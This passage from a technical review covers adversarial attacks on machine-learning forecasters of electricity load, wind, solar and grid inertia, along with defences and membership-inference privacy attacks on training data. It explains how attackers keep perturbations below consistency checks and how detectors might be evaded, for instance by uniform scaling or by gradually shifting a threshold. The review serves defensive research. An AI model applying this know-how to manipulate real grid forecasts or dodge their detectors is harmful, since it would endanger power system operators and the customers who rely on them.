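| Single wind farms | 12.90% | 13.01% | 15.30% |
| Germany, from weather maps | 5.24% | 5.22% | 46.18% |

The noise column is a control that load forecasting studies usually lack. For each forecast, the researchers drew 100 random perturbations and kept the worst, which still had almost no effect.

Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs explains the difference between the two forecasters, and a calculation for linear models supports this explanation. The German model uses five maps, containing 42,500 wind speeds in total, for each hour it predicts. If all the weights were equal, a perturbation aligned with them would move a linear forecast about 200 times as far as a random one. For a wind farm with eight forecast wind speeds, the factor is about three.

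The German model's response also makes no physical sense. The researchers calculated from the power curve of a common turbine that a 0.5 metre-per-second change in wind speed should never alter output by more than 10% of capacity, but the attack moved the forecast by several times that. The farm model's response made more sense. To steer its forecast to a chosen shape, the attacker had to change the wind speeds by about twenty times the original limit, and the altered speeds then often had the same shape as the false forecast.

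An operator would probably notice an error of 46% of national wind capacity. A forecast with a believable level and the wrong shape is harder to spot, so Heinrich and colleagues also tried to make the forecast rise, fall, stay flat or zigzag. They scored the models' resistance with two numbers:

$$\text{PRS} = \exp\left(1 - \frac{E_{\text{after}}}{E_{\text{before}}}\right), \qquad \text{DRS} = \exp\left(1 - \frac{D_{\text{before}}}{D_{\text{after}}}\right)$$

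$E$ is the forecast's distance from the truth and $D$ is its distance from the attacker's target. PRS and DRS are both capped at 1, and a score of 1 means the attack achieved nothing. If an attack doubles the error, PRS drops to 0.37, and if it halves the distance to the target, DRS drops to 0.37. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, so a model has to do well on both. For all four shapes, the farm model scored at least 0.86 and the German model at most 0.01. Adversarial training made the German model much more robust but somewhat less accurate.

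*Adversarial false data injection attacks on deep learning-based short-term wind speed forecasting*, by Yang, Liang and colleagues, attacks predictions of wind speed instead of power. The attack uses particle swarm optimisation, which moves many candidate perturbations at once towards the best found so far and needs no gradients. According to the review *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023), altering the weather data by 5% moved predictions one to three hours ahead by more than 60% in every season. Percentage errors can exaggerate the effect on power. For example, a forecast of 1.6 metres per second when the true speed is 1 is a 60% error, but turbines produce nothing at either speed.

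For solar power, *On Vulnerability of Renewable Energy Forecasting* (2023) describes a decision-aware attack on online weather data, in which the attacker chooses the changes that cost the power system most. The researchers tested it on a standard 30-bus network. The review reports that 10% changes to the weather data more than tripled the average error of the solar forecast and cost the simulated system more than $700 every ten minutes. Some simulated attacks caused the system to collapse. According to the review, however, an operator could easily notice changes to a single kind of data, particularly weather forecasts that anyone can look up.

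### Forecasts of grid inertia

Conventional generators have heavy spinning parts, whose stored energy slows any change in the grid's frequency. Engineers call this inertia. If the spinning machines store energy $E$ (in megawatt-seconds) and the grid suddenly loses $\Delta P$ megawatts of generation, the frequency starts to fall at a rate of

$$\frac{\Delta P\, f_0}{2E}$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency. On a 50 hertz grid with 100,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy, losing a 1,000 MW plant makes the frequency fall by 0.25 hertz per second at first. Wind and solar plants usually connect through power electronics and add little inertia, so $E$ now varies a good deal from day to day, and operators want to forecast it. NESO, which runs the British grid, has used a machine-learning inertia forecast since 2021, though only for Scotland.

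The direction of an error also matters for inertia forecasts. If the forecast is too low, the operator buys fast reserves it doesn't need. If it is too high, the frequency falls faster than planned after a plant fails, and the reserves may respond too late. For this reason, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Risk-Aware Objective-Based Forecasting in Inertia Management* for training forecasting models on the consequences of their errors and accounting for operators' aversion to risk.

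Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability and Impact of Machine Learning-Based Inertia Forecasting*, designed an attack on the same principle. The attacker alters the load and generation forecasts fed to the inertia forecaster during training or use. A large forecast error might set off a consistency check, so the attacker looks for changes that raise operating costs sharply while keeping the error small. The review reports that altering the inputs by 5% made the MAPE of the inertia forecast only 2–3% larger than normal. An operator who monitored only accuracy could easily miss such an attack, although Yang and colleagues describe its effect on operating costs as significant.

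### Buildings and connected devices

The main attack experiment on a whole building's load forecast is still the 2018 test in *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?*, which used a simulated Seattle office. The forecaster was a recurrent network whose inputs included temperatures, thermostat settings, solar radiation and the number of people in the building, and the attacker changed the temperature and occupancy data. According to the review, the rise in MAPE was 5.29% to 25.9%. Occupancy counts come from sensors inside the building, so an attack on a building's forecast need not go through a weather provider. But the experiment covered only one simulated building and an old type of network, and it did not measure what the bad forecasts would have cost.

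Heating, cooling and other flexible devices appear more often in studies of controllers, which decide what a device should do and may not forecast anything. *Adversarial Attack for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Demand Response* (2021) attacked a controller that had learned by trial and error when to shift consumption. In another experiment listed in the review, false data on weather, load and energy storage increased the hour-to-hour changes in demand from a group of such controllers by 41%. These results show that devices acting on false data can disturb demand, but they give little evidence of how well a forecast of heating or cooling demand would hold up.

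The review also describes an attack that a customer could carry out alone. In a scheme where users report their planned consumption for the next day, the attacker reports false figures so that other users move their consumption to different hours. The attacker can then run appliances when power is cheapest.

There seem to be no published attacks on forecasts of vehicle-charging demand. The review lists none, and in the poisoning study that ended with restricted car charging, the false forecast was of solar output. A charger that uses a price forecast to pick the cheapest hours of the night faces the same problem as the factory. It should be unaffected when all the forecast prices rise together, but charging should cost more when cheap and expensive hours are swapped, though nobody appears to have measured how much more.

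## Detecting altered inputs and training forecasters to resist them

A defender can train a forecaster to be less sensitive to altered inputs, or check the inputs and reject suspicious ones. Even when there is no attack, the training usually makes forecasts a little worse, and the checks raise false alarms. The hardest test for any defence is an attacker who knows how it works, and few load forecasting studies have included one.

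### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the error small on past data. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the error small on the worst inputs an attacker could make from that data:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \max_{\delta_n}\ \big(y_n - f_\theta(x_n+\delta_n)\big)^2$$

Here $y_n$ is the actual demand in example $n$, and each perturbation $\delta_n$ must stay within the budget. The training software repeats four steps:

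1. Take a small batch of past examples.
2. Attack the current model on each one, for instance with projected gradient descent, to find the perturbation that raises its error most.
3. Adjust $\theta$ to reduce the error on the perturbed examples.
4. Take the next batch and attack the updated model afresh.

If a linear forecaster has weights $w_i$ and its error on an example is $r$, an attacker who can change each input by up to $e$ can raise the absolute error to $|r| + e\sum_i |w_i|$. Adversarial training therefore penalises the sum of the absolute weights. Of the two models from earlier, one has weights of +30 and −20 on neighbouring hours and the other has +5 and +5. This penalty strongly favours the second, which forecasts almost as well and moves a fifth as far under attack.

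The penalty also shrinks weights that reflect real patterns of electricity use. If an input usually varies by less than the budget, training pushes its weight towards zero even when it carries useful information, and the forecaster reacts too little to real changes in the weather. *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), which first applied the method to load forecasting, therefore had to balance error under attack against error without one. Adversarial training can also make a model reveal more about the households in its training data.

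Knowing about the training helps an attacker little, because step 2 already assumes full access to the model. The training protects only against the kind and size of perturbation it used, and how well it works depends on how good the attack in step 2 was. It also takes a lot of computation for large pretrained models, and a customer who rents one through a paid service cannot do it.

### Training against missing inputs

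The clearest figures on the drawbacks of adversarial training come from *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting*, by Wangkun Xu and Fei Teng of Imperial College London. The attacker blocks data instead of falsifying it, which is easier for someone who has broken into a communication link. The forecaster predicts a city's hourly load from six weather inputs and the calendar. The attacker can block any of the weather inputs, and the operator fills each gap with either zero or the input's average value.

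The attacker knows the model completely and uses exact search to find the most damaging combination of inputs to block. Blocking three of the six inputs usually did as much damage as the attacker could achieve when allowed to block all six. During training, Xu and Teng summed three equally weighted errors: the error on complete data, the error under the attack that raises the forecast most, and the error under the attack that lowers it most.

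After this training, attacks generally moved the forecast less than half as far as before. Xu and Teng measured that distance from the model's own forecast on complete data, so the result shows stability and not accuracy. The price on complete data was as follows:

| Training | MAPE on complete test data | Increase in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.07% | – | – |
| Adversarial, gaps filled with averages | 6.88% | 0.81 | 13% |
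| Adversarial, gaps filled with zero | 6.95% | 0.88 | 14% |

The paper's summary reports the increase in error as 1% MAPE, meaning about one percentage point. At a demand of 8,000 MW, an increase of 0.88 points adds about 70 MW of error in a typical hour.

Whether adversarial training is worth this loss of accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an attack adds ten points of error and adversarial training cuts this to five. The training saves five points in each attacked hour and adds 0.88 points in every other hour, so it lowers the average error only if attackers are active more than about 15% of the time. Operators don't expect attacks that often. The case for adversarial training therefore depends on large errors doing disproportionate harm, as when a low forecast leads to load shedding.

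The setup limits how well these figures generalize. The network was small, and its 6% error is about four times that of the Swiss forecasters, probably because it didn't use past load. Xu and Teng also split the hours at random between training and testing, so most test hours were close in time to training hours, which tends to make a model look more accurate than it is.

### Bayesian forecasters

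Ordinary training produces one set of parameters. Bayesian training produces a probability distribution over parameters, giving more weight to those that explain the past data well. The forecast is then an average over many sets drawn from it:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_{\theta_k}(x)$$

Averaging can shrink weights that are accidents of training. If a model with weights of +30 and −20 fits past data as well as one with −20 and +30, a Bayesian forecaster averages them to get +5 and +5. Weights that reflect real behaviour, such as extra cooling demand on hot afternoons, appear in every model, so averaging preserves them.

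This may explain why the method seems to lose so little accuracy. Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2022) prove in *Robust Load Forecasting towards Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Learning* that their version makes forecasts more robust to several kinds of attack without making them less accurate. Exact Bayesian training is too slow for large networks, so they used an approximation. In their experiments, the approximation was more robust than four other recent methods and kept its accuracy on unaltered data. An attacker who knows the method can still compute the gradient of the averaged forecast and exploit the weights that all the models share.

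### Robust regression

Robust regression is meant to limit the effect of poisoned training data. Ordinary regression minimises squared errors, so one very wrong record can pull the fit towards it. Suppose the load at a certain hour was 100 MW in each of the last five weeks, and someone changes one record to 200 MW. The average, which minimises squared errors, rises to 120 MW, while the median, which minimises absolute errors, stays at 100 MW.

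Statisticians describe this resistance with the breakdown point, the largest share of corrupted data an estimator can tolerate before its error may become large. The breakdown point is one half for the median but zero for the average, because a single record that is false enough can shift the average by any amount.

Luo and colleagues (2018) multiplied past load values by random factors to benchmark four common types of forecaster. They reported that support vector regression, which doesn't square large errors, was the most robust, closely followed by ordinary linear regression. *Robust regression models for load forecasting* (Hong, 2018) summarises three more robust models that the same researchers then proposed. Two of them fit the data, reduce the influence of records that fit badly, and refit until the results stabilise.

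Jiao, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Cyberattack-resilient load forecasting with adaptive robust regression*, discard the worst-fitting records and use the data to decide how many to discard. It is difficult to remove the false records and still keep enough good ones. *Robust regression for electricity demand forecasting against cyberattacks* (2023) found that methods that tune themselves to the data do this much better than methods with fixed settings.

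All of these methods identify a bad record by its distance from the fitted model, which fails if false records have already distorted the model. Good records then look like outliers, and the method discards them. *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* calls this swamping and tries to avoid it by reducing the influence of suspicious records gradually instead of deleting them. Without an attack, its model had an average MAPE of 4.1% on New England data, about the same as Tao's vanilla benchmark, so robustness barely reduced accuracy on this data.

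An attacker who knows that the defense discards outliers would avoid creating them. If someone raises every load record by 3%, the records remain consistent with one another, and the regression learns to forecast demand 3% too high. Discarding outliers can also remove real extremes, such as the few days of severe cold that a forecaster most needs to learn from.

### What randomized smoothing can certify

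The defences so far offer evidence of robustness from particular attacks. Randomized smoothing can offer a guarantee. The defender adds random noise to the input many times, runs the forecaster on each noisy copy and averages the results:

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x+\eta)\right], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The smoothed forecast $g$ cannot change abruptly, because nearby inputs produce largely overlapping sets of noisy copies. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, calculate how far it can move. If $C$ is the variance of the forecasts across the noisy copies, then $g$ moves by less than $\varepsilon$ as long as the total change to the input is smaller than

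$$R = \sigma\sqrt{\ln\left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{C}\right)}$$

where the total change is the square root of the sum of squared changes.

The linear forecaster uses 24 temperatures, each with a weight of 10 MW per °F. If noise with a standard deviation of 2°F is added to each temperature, the forecasts vary with a standard deviation of about 98 MW. If the operator can tolerate a shift of 100 MW, the formula gives $R \approx 1.7$°F. An attacker who spreads that change evenly over all 24 hours can alter each temperature by only about a third of a degree.

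The formula is cautious because it assumes the worst forecaster with that variance. Zhang and Frank tighten it by also measuring the gradient of the smoothed forecast. For the linear example, this gives the exact answer, 2.0°F. But a budget of 4°F on every temperature is a total change of 19.6°F, and the certified shift for that budget is 960 MW, the same as the worst case without smoothing. Smoothing does not change a linear forecaster, because the noise averages out. It can help a neural network by flattening steep local slopes, but a valid certificate for a realistic budget may still be too wide to use.

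A certificate holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the defence, which none of the other methods here guarantees. The operator can calculate it from the input that arrives, altered or not. If the alteration was smaller than $R$, the forecast from the true input lies within $\varepsilon$ of the forecast the operator sees. Both forecasts may still be wrong, because the certificate only limits the difference between them. It also holds only with high probability, because the operator estimates $C$ from a limited number of noisy copies. Zhang and Frank tested the method on a network that estimates the rotation angle of handwritten digits, not on load forecasting.

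*Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) gives certificates for forecasters that assign probabilities to a range of outcomes. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to forecasters that predict several series together. Its bound limits how far an attack can change the predicted probabilities, but for ten series it gives no guarantee once the total change exceeds about a third of $\sigma$.

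They also compared smoothing with a form of adversarial training on electricity data. The attacker tries to distort the forecast for one of ten series by altering only the others, as if someone falsified the neighbours' meters. The table gives the forecast error as weighted quantile loss, which scores a predicted range. Lower values are better.

| Other series altered | No defence | Smoothing | Adversarial training |
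|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.291 | 0.224 | 0.234 |
| 1 | 0.436 | 0.594 | 0.494 |
| 3 | 0.725 | 0.458 | 0.808 |
| 5 | 0.914 | 0.928 | 0.527 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 1.010 | 0.616 |
| 9 | 1.032 | 0.892 | 0.647 |

Both defences lowered the error even without an attack, which contradicts the usual trade-off between robustness and accuracy. The undefended model had probably overfitted its training data, and adding noise or perturbations during training corrected that. When the attacker altered only one series, both defences did worse than no defence. Adversarial training was clearly better when five or more series were altered, though it was trained on the same kind of attack used in the test. The results vary enough that small differences probably mean little.

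### Comparing forecasts from shortened inputs

A customer who rents a pretrained time-series model can't retrain it but can check what goes in. In December 2025, Ma and colleagues proposed a check that uses the ability of these models to accept inputs of different lengths. Given 480 hourly readings, the defender does the following:

1. Split the readings into two series of 240, one with the odd-numbered readings and one with the even-numbered.
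2. Forecast from each series separately.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two forecasts.
4. Reject the input if the correlation falls below a threshold.

An attacker tunes a perturbation to the full series, so its effect should change when half of the readings are removed. Forecasts from an unaltered series should mostly agree despite the missing readings. The defender sets the threshold for rejecting an input using only unaltered data, so no examples of attacks are needed. In one test, Ma and colleagues set it at 0.915, which wrongly rejected one of 66 unaltered inputs.

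The experiments covered three models, with data on a transformer's oil temperature, load in Northern Illinois and national consumption in Romania. The main attack estimated gradients through queries and was not designed around the detector. The ranges for TimeGPT cover three ways of shortening the input.

| Model | Data | Clean inputs rejected | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | Transformer | 0–4.5% | 97.0–100% |
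| TimeGPT | Illinois | 0.7–5.2% | 95.5–99.3% |
| TimeGPT | Romania | 0% | 92.7–96.3% |
| Time-LLM | Transformer | 7.2% | 91.3% |
| Time-LLM | Illinois | 3.5% | 99.1% |
| Time-LLM | Romania | 1.0% | 98.0% |
| TimesFM | Transformer | 2.9% | 98.1% |
| TimesFM | Illinois | 3.9% | 99.0% |
| TimesFM | Romania | 0% | 100% |

White-box attacks on TimesFM did no better against the detector, which caught at least 99% of them on the Illinois data. But each test used only about 65 to 135 clean inputs, and even catching all of 100 attacks is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 3%. False alarms were often several times more common than the roughly 1% that Ma and colleagues had aimed for. The defender can trade one error for the other. On the transformer data, raising the permitted false-alarm rate from 1% to 3% cut TimesFM's missed attacks from 8.7% to 2.9% but raised the actual false-alarm rate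 from 1.9% to 5.8%.

Ma and colleagues note that about 30% of the attacks that got through did no damage, but one of the others tripled the forecast's average error.

They argue that an attacker can't adapt to the detector without knowing how the defender will shorten the input. They tested this with an attack that alters only 40% of the readings, and the detector caught 99% of the attempts. But that attack wasn't designed to evade the detector. A stricter test would search for perturbations that shift the forecasts from the full and shortened inputs in the same direction. Once the defender has chosen a way to shorten the input, it also keeps using it, which gives an attacker time to work it out.

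The uniform scaling attack described earlier doesn't need such a search. If a model rescales its inputs, raising every reading by 10% raises the forecasts from both halves by 10%, which leaves their correlation unchanged. Ma and colleagues also measured the distance between forecasts, which worked better than correlation on the Illinois data. But uniform scaling would increase that distance by only 10%.

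### Detecting, repairing and auditing

Rejecting an input leaves the operator without a forecast, so Shi and colleagues designed a system that also tries to repair rejected inputs. Its detector hides the most recent readings, uses the forecaster to predict them from the earlier ones and compares the prediction with the actual readings. Six small models each score one kind of evidence, such as the time of day, the shape of the forecast or the size of the prediction error. A seventh combines their scores and accepts or rejects the input. Shi and colleagues trained all seven together, with penalties for missed attacks, false alarms and delay.

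For a rejected input, the repair step finds the most similar window in the same customer's clean history. It separates the suspicious readings into a slow trend and four levels of finer detail, then shrinks the detail by an amount tuned to the clean window. If no past window is similar enough, the system instead uses a persistence forecast, which carries recent demand forward.

The tests used hourly data from PJM, Romania and individual customers, and simulated two kinds of attack, one that estimates gradients through queries and one that generates realistic-looking anomalies. Shi and colleagues report F1, the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are real and the share of attacks detected. Because half of the test inputs were altered, a detector that flagged every input would score 0.67.

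The best configuration, built on Time-LLM, scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on every combination of dataset and attack. Under the query attack, both TimesFM versions scored only 0.78 to 0.79 on two of the three datasets, and the other Time-LLM version scored 0.78 on one of them. TimeGPT's built-in anomaly detector never scored above 0.32. An ordinary neural network combining the same evidence scored 0.951, against 0.965 for the best version, so the elaborate training added little.

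Repair cut the squared error in the inputs, measured relative to the variance of the clean readings, by 35% to 83%. Replacing a whole window with its average would score 1 on this scale, but the repaired inputs scored between 1.6 and 1.9 on the two regional datasets and far higher on the customer data. A few nearly flat windows may dominate these averages. If they don't, the repaired readings were further from the truth than a flat line, and the original attacks were too large to count as subtle. The repaired inputs still improved the forecasts, cutting the error by 39–89% for Time-LLM and by 9–45% for TimesFM.

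Detection and repair took 7.95 milliseconds on average and 14.50 at worst, on a workstation with a powerful graphics card. A standard for control messages in substations sets a limit of 16 milliseconds, which must also cover transmission. Hourly load forecasting could allow a much longer delay.

In a separate audit step, an AI agent, Claude Code, reads equipment logs and reports suspected attacks to a person, citing the log entries. In simulated logs covering 30 days, it found 14 of 18 attacks and raised five false alarms. The attacks targeted control equipment and communications, so the experiment did not test whether the agent would notice a manipulated load forecast.

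Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who can query the forecaster and knows how the defence works, but not its exact settings. Neither simulated attack used that knowledge of the defence. The detector also learned from labelled examples of the same two attacks, whereas Ma and colleagues' check needs only clean data. The reported scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the detector would catch an unfamiliar attack or one designed to evade it.

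### False alarms and heatwaves

An operator who forecasts every hour makes 8,760 forecasts a year. If a detector wrongly rejects 1% of them, that is about 88 false alarms, or one every four days. The rates in these studies are often higher:

| False-alarm rate | Where it occurred | Alarms a year for one hourly forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Time-LLM, Romania | 88 |
| 2.2% | Shi and colleagues' best detector | 193 |
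| 3.9% | TimesFM, Illinois | 342 |
| 7.2% | Time-LLM, transformer | 631 |

A utility that checked 1,000 neighbourhood forecasts every hour at the 1% rate would get 240 false alarms a day.

False alarms are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. Suppose an attacker alters 24 of the year's forecasts. Shi and colleagues' best detector, which catches 96% of attacks, would raise about 23 correct alarms and 192 false ones, so only about one alarm in nine would be correct. Its F1 would fall from 0.965 on the test data, half of which was altered, to about 0.19 because attacks would be rarer.

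False alarms also come in clusters, because one unusual afternoon stays in a history of 256 hourly readings for more than ten days. Unusual afternoons are most likely during a heatwave, which resembles an attack in the ways these detectors measure. Demand rises above anything in the recent readings, the latest hours break the usual pattern, and a forecast made from earlier readings has a large error. The COVID-19 pandemic is another real event that changed demand sharply, according to *Robust Deep Gaussian Process based Probabilistic Electrical Load Forecasting against Anomalous Events* (2021).

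Repair is also weakest on such days, because the customer's history contains few similar ones. In Shi and colleagues' tests on rare events, the system attempted repair on 55% of rejected inputs, compared with 94% in ordinary conditions. Repair removed 29% of the input error instead of 62%, and it made the forecast worse in 9.7% of cases instead of 2.1%. When the system does not repair an input, it carries recent demand forward, so its forecast is too low on the first day of a heatwave. An attacker who knew this could set off the alarm on purpose to cause that error.

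To adapt a detector to changing conditions, Ma and colleagues updated its threshold with each input it accepted. This cut missed attacks on the Illinois data from 6.8% to 3.9% but raised false alarms from 1.0% to 2.9%. An attacker might exploit these updates by altering the readings a little more each week to gradually move the threshold. The researchers' tests did not cover this.

Evidence from outside the forecaster's inputs is better at distinguishing real unusual conditions from falsified ones. A real heatwave shows up at many weather stations and in the demand measured at substations, while a falsified feed usually does not match them. A false alarm does much less harm if it prompts a dispatcher to compare these sources, and perhaps to schedule extra reserve in the meantime, than if it automatically replaces the forecast.

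## What a load forecaster reveals about the households it was trained on

Training fits a load forecaster's parameters to the meter readings of particular homes. Although the trained forecaster doesn't contain those readings, someone who can query it may be able to work out whether a given household was in the training data, or what kind of household it is. The attacker does this by comparing the forecasts with what they already know, and doesn't need to falsify any data.

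### Membership inference as a game

Researchers define membership inference as a game between an attacker and a challenger, who holds the data. Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, set out the game for forecasting models at two levels. The record-level game has three steps:

1. The challenger picks some households at random and trains a forecaster on their data.
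2. The challenger tosses a coin. On heads, they take a record from the training data. On tails, they take one from a household that played no part in the training.
3. The attacker receives the record, queries the forecaster and guesses which way the coin fell.

A record is one training example, made up of a stretch of past readings and the readings that followed it. The training software cuts each household's history into overlapping windows, so one home can contribute thousands of records. In the user-level game, the attacker receives many records from a single household and guesses whether that household's data was used for training.

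The attacker knows the model's design and how the challenger trained it, and has similar data from other households, but can't see the model's parameters.

### What a correct guess reveals

A correct guess shows only that the training data included the household. It doesn't disclose the household's readings, because the attacker must already have them to make the guess. Those readings usually reveal far more about the residents than membership does.

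Finding out that a household was in a forecaster's training data matters when the households in that data share something sensitive. If a utility trained a forecaster only on customers in a debt-relief scheme, correctly guessing that a household was in the training data would reveal its debt, but the same guess would reveal almost nothing if the data covered every home in a city.

Johansson and colleagues accept that revealing whether a household was in the training data may not by itself breach anyone's privacy. They treat such a leak as a warning sign, because a model that leaks membership has memorized something about its training data, and an attacker can use membership inference as part of a data reconstruction attack. Membership inference is mainly useful in audits, where owners attack their own models before releasing them. In *Privacy Risks in Time Series Models*, the master's thesis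 behind the paper, Johansson and Olsson (2025) note that a real attacker would probably not know the model's exact design or have data from exactly the same source as the training data.

### Why false positives matter most

Two rates describe how well an attack works. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attacker flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members flagged. A more cautious attacker lowers both.

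Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 households, of which 100 were in the training data. An attack that is right 60% of the time on both members and non-members flags 60 members and 3,960 non-members, so only one flag in 67 is correct. Another attack finds 5% of members with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags five members and about ten non-members, so about a third of its flags are correct. The second attack has lower accuracy when members and non-members are weighted equally, but only its flags give the attacker much reason to believe that a particular household was in the training data.

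Johansson and Olsson follow Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, because false positives make every flag less credible, while missed training-set members only reduce the number of people exposed.

A common alternative is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It is the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC averages over all false-positive rates, an attack can score close to 0.5 and still identify a few people with near certainty.

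### The likelihood-ratio attack

An obvious way to attack a forecaster is to flag any record that it predicts well. But some records are easy for every model. A warehouse with constant refrigeration is predictable whether or not the forecaster trained on it, while a home with irregular habits may have a large error even if it did. The likelihood-ratio attack corrects for this by estimating how difficult each record is:

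1. The attacker trains many shadow models, which imitate the real forecaster, on different random sets of households. Some of these sets include the record and some don't.
2. The attacker runs the record through every shadow model and calculates a signal, such as the forecast error.
3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the signals from the models that trained on the record, and another to the signals from the models that didn't.
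4. The attacker calculates the same signal $s$ from the real forecaster and compares its probability density under the two distributions:

$$\Lambda = \frac{p\left(s \mid \mathcal{N}(\mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)\right)}{p\left(s \mid \mathcal{N}(\mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)\right)}$$

Suppose the error on a record averages 4% for shadow models trained on it and 6% for the others, with a standard deviation of one point for both groups. If the real forecaster's error is 4.5%, the likelihood ratio is about 2.7, which suggests that the record was in its training data. For another record with averages of 12% and 14%, an error of 12.5% gives the same ratio, although the forecast is much worse.

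This is the online version of the attack, in which the attacker must train new shadow models for each target. In the offline version, the attacker trains shadow models once, on other households, and so has only the second distribution. The attacker checks whether the real forecaster's error is unusually small for a model that never trained on the record.

For the user-level game, Johansson and colleagues multiply the scores of all the household's windows, so weak evidence adds up quickly. If 1,000 windows each have a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000. This exaggerates the evidence, because multiplying treats the windows as independent, but neighbouring windows share all but one hour. The researchers need the scores only to rank households, so the exaggeration matters less than it would if the product were read as a probability.

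### Results for electricity and brain recordings

Johansson and colleagues attacked an LSTM forecaster and N-HiTS, a feed-forward network that forecasts at several time scales and adds up the results. They used hourly electricity consumption from customers in Portugal and recordings of patients' brain activity (EEG) from a hospital in Philadelphia. Each forecaster predicted the next 20 time steps from the previous 100.

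For each run, the researchers drew 100 people or customers at random. They used 20 for training, 20 for deciding when to stop training, 20 as non-members, and 40 for the offline attacker's shadow models. They stopped training once accuracy on the second group no longer improved, which limits memorization. Each electricity customer contributed 15,000 hours of data, or 14,881 overlapping windows. The researchers trained 64 shadow models for each attack that used them, and averaged the results over five runs.

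The likelihood-ratio attack was tested with one signal at a time and with six signals combined. Two other attacks also used shadow models. One, called RMIA, compares how well the forecaster fits the target record with how well it fits random other records. The other trains a neural network to recognise members from pairs of actual and forecast series. The table shows the true-positive rates for the best version of each attack on the electricity data in the online setting. The false-positive rate is 0.1% for single windows and zero for whole customers. The bottom row gives the calculated rates for an attacker who ranks targets at random.

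| Attack | N-HiTS, single windows | N-HiTS, whole customers | LSTM, single windows | LSTM, whole customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio, one signal | 2.2% | 53% | 3.5% | 38% |
| Likelihood ratio, six signals | 2.3% | 48% | 4.2% | 34% |
| RMIA | 1.2% | 73% | 1.2% | 19% |
| Trained neural network | 6.7% | 65% | 4.8% | 34% |
| Random ranking | 0.1% | 5% | 0.1% | 5% |

An audit that tested only single windows could badly understate the privacy risk. RMIA found about one in 80 N-HiTS training windows, but it identified nearly three-quarters of the training customers.

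The customer-level figures are less certain than they look. Each run had only 20 non-members, so "zero false positives" means that the attack ranked some training customers above all 20, not that it would make no false positives among 10,000 non-members. A random ranking would put about one training customer in 21 above all 20 non-members, which is where the 5% in the table comes from. The results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of roughly 10 to 30 percentage points. The researchers set each threshold knowing which customers were in the training set, while a real attacker would have to choose one in advance.

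The online attacker also has a large advantage because their shadow models train on random halves of the same 40 customers who make up the members and non-members. Offline, the best attack found 13% of N-HiTS's training customers and 9% of the LSTM's, not far above the 5% expected by chance. Johansson and colleagues suspect that 100 very different customers are too few for one group of 40 to represent another. An attacker with data from many more customers might do better offline, but the researchers didn't test this.

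Attacks on the EEG forecasters were more successful than those on the electricity forecasters. Several attacks identified everyone in N-HiTS's training data with no false positives, and the best identified 23% of individual training windows at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For the LSTM, the best attack identified 41% of the people. Brain signals differ a lot from person to person, while electricity customers tend to have more similar daily routines. The EEG data also had three channels, compared with one for the electricity data.

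### Forecast horizon and number of participants

Johansson and colleagues also attacked N-HiTS on the electricity data with forecast horizons of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 hours. Longer horizons generally made single windows easier to identify, presumably because each forecast gave the attacker more values to compare with the actual ones. For whole customers, the attack that used a trained neural network kept improving as the horizon grew, while the likelihood-ratio attacks peaked at around 20 hours and then declined. This test used a single random split of the customers, so the peak could be due to chance.

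Attacks became less successful at both levels as the number of training customers grew from 10 to 20 to 40. This makes sense, because each customer then has less influence on the parameters. A utility would probably train a shared forecaster on thousands of customers, so the main results may greatly overstate the risk for such a model. They are more relevant to forecasters for a small neighbourhood or a few buildings.

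An attacker may need only part of a customer's history. In a test on the EEG data, user-level attacks remained strong when the attacker had only a small fraction of each person's windows.

### Whether the electricity customers are homes

Johansson and colleagues almost certainly did not use household customers, although they describe the electricity data as coming from 370 Portuguese households. This is because they kept only customers who averaged 200 to 2,000 units an hour, where each hourly figure is the sum of four quarter-hour readings.

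Trindade (2015), who donated the data, explains in *ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014* that the readings are in kilowatts and that users must divide them by four to get kilowatt-hours. The range the researchers kept is therefore 50 to 500 kWh an hour. The London homes that Radovanovic, Delgado Fernandez and colleagues studied in *Inferring the Hidden* used an average of 3,688 kWh a year, or 0.42 kWh an hour. The smallest customer in the Portuguese experiment used as much as about 120 of these homes, and the largest as much as nearly 1,200.

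Trindade calls the 370 sources "points/clients", never households. *Electricity Load Diagrams*, a page on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, calls them substations. They seem more likely to be businesses, since Rodrigues and Trindade discuss forecasting for companies that buy electricity in bulk and resell it, and Trindade's address there is at a firm called Elergone Energia. In any case, the filter removed the smallest customers, who were the most likely to be homes.

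The experiment shows that forecasters trained on a few large electricity users can reveal whether particular data was used to train them, but it is only indirect evidence about homes. A home's hourly consumption is more erratic than a large site's, so a forecaster might learn less about each home, or it might memorize the irregularities that make the home easy to recognize.

### Trend and seasonality as signals

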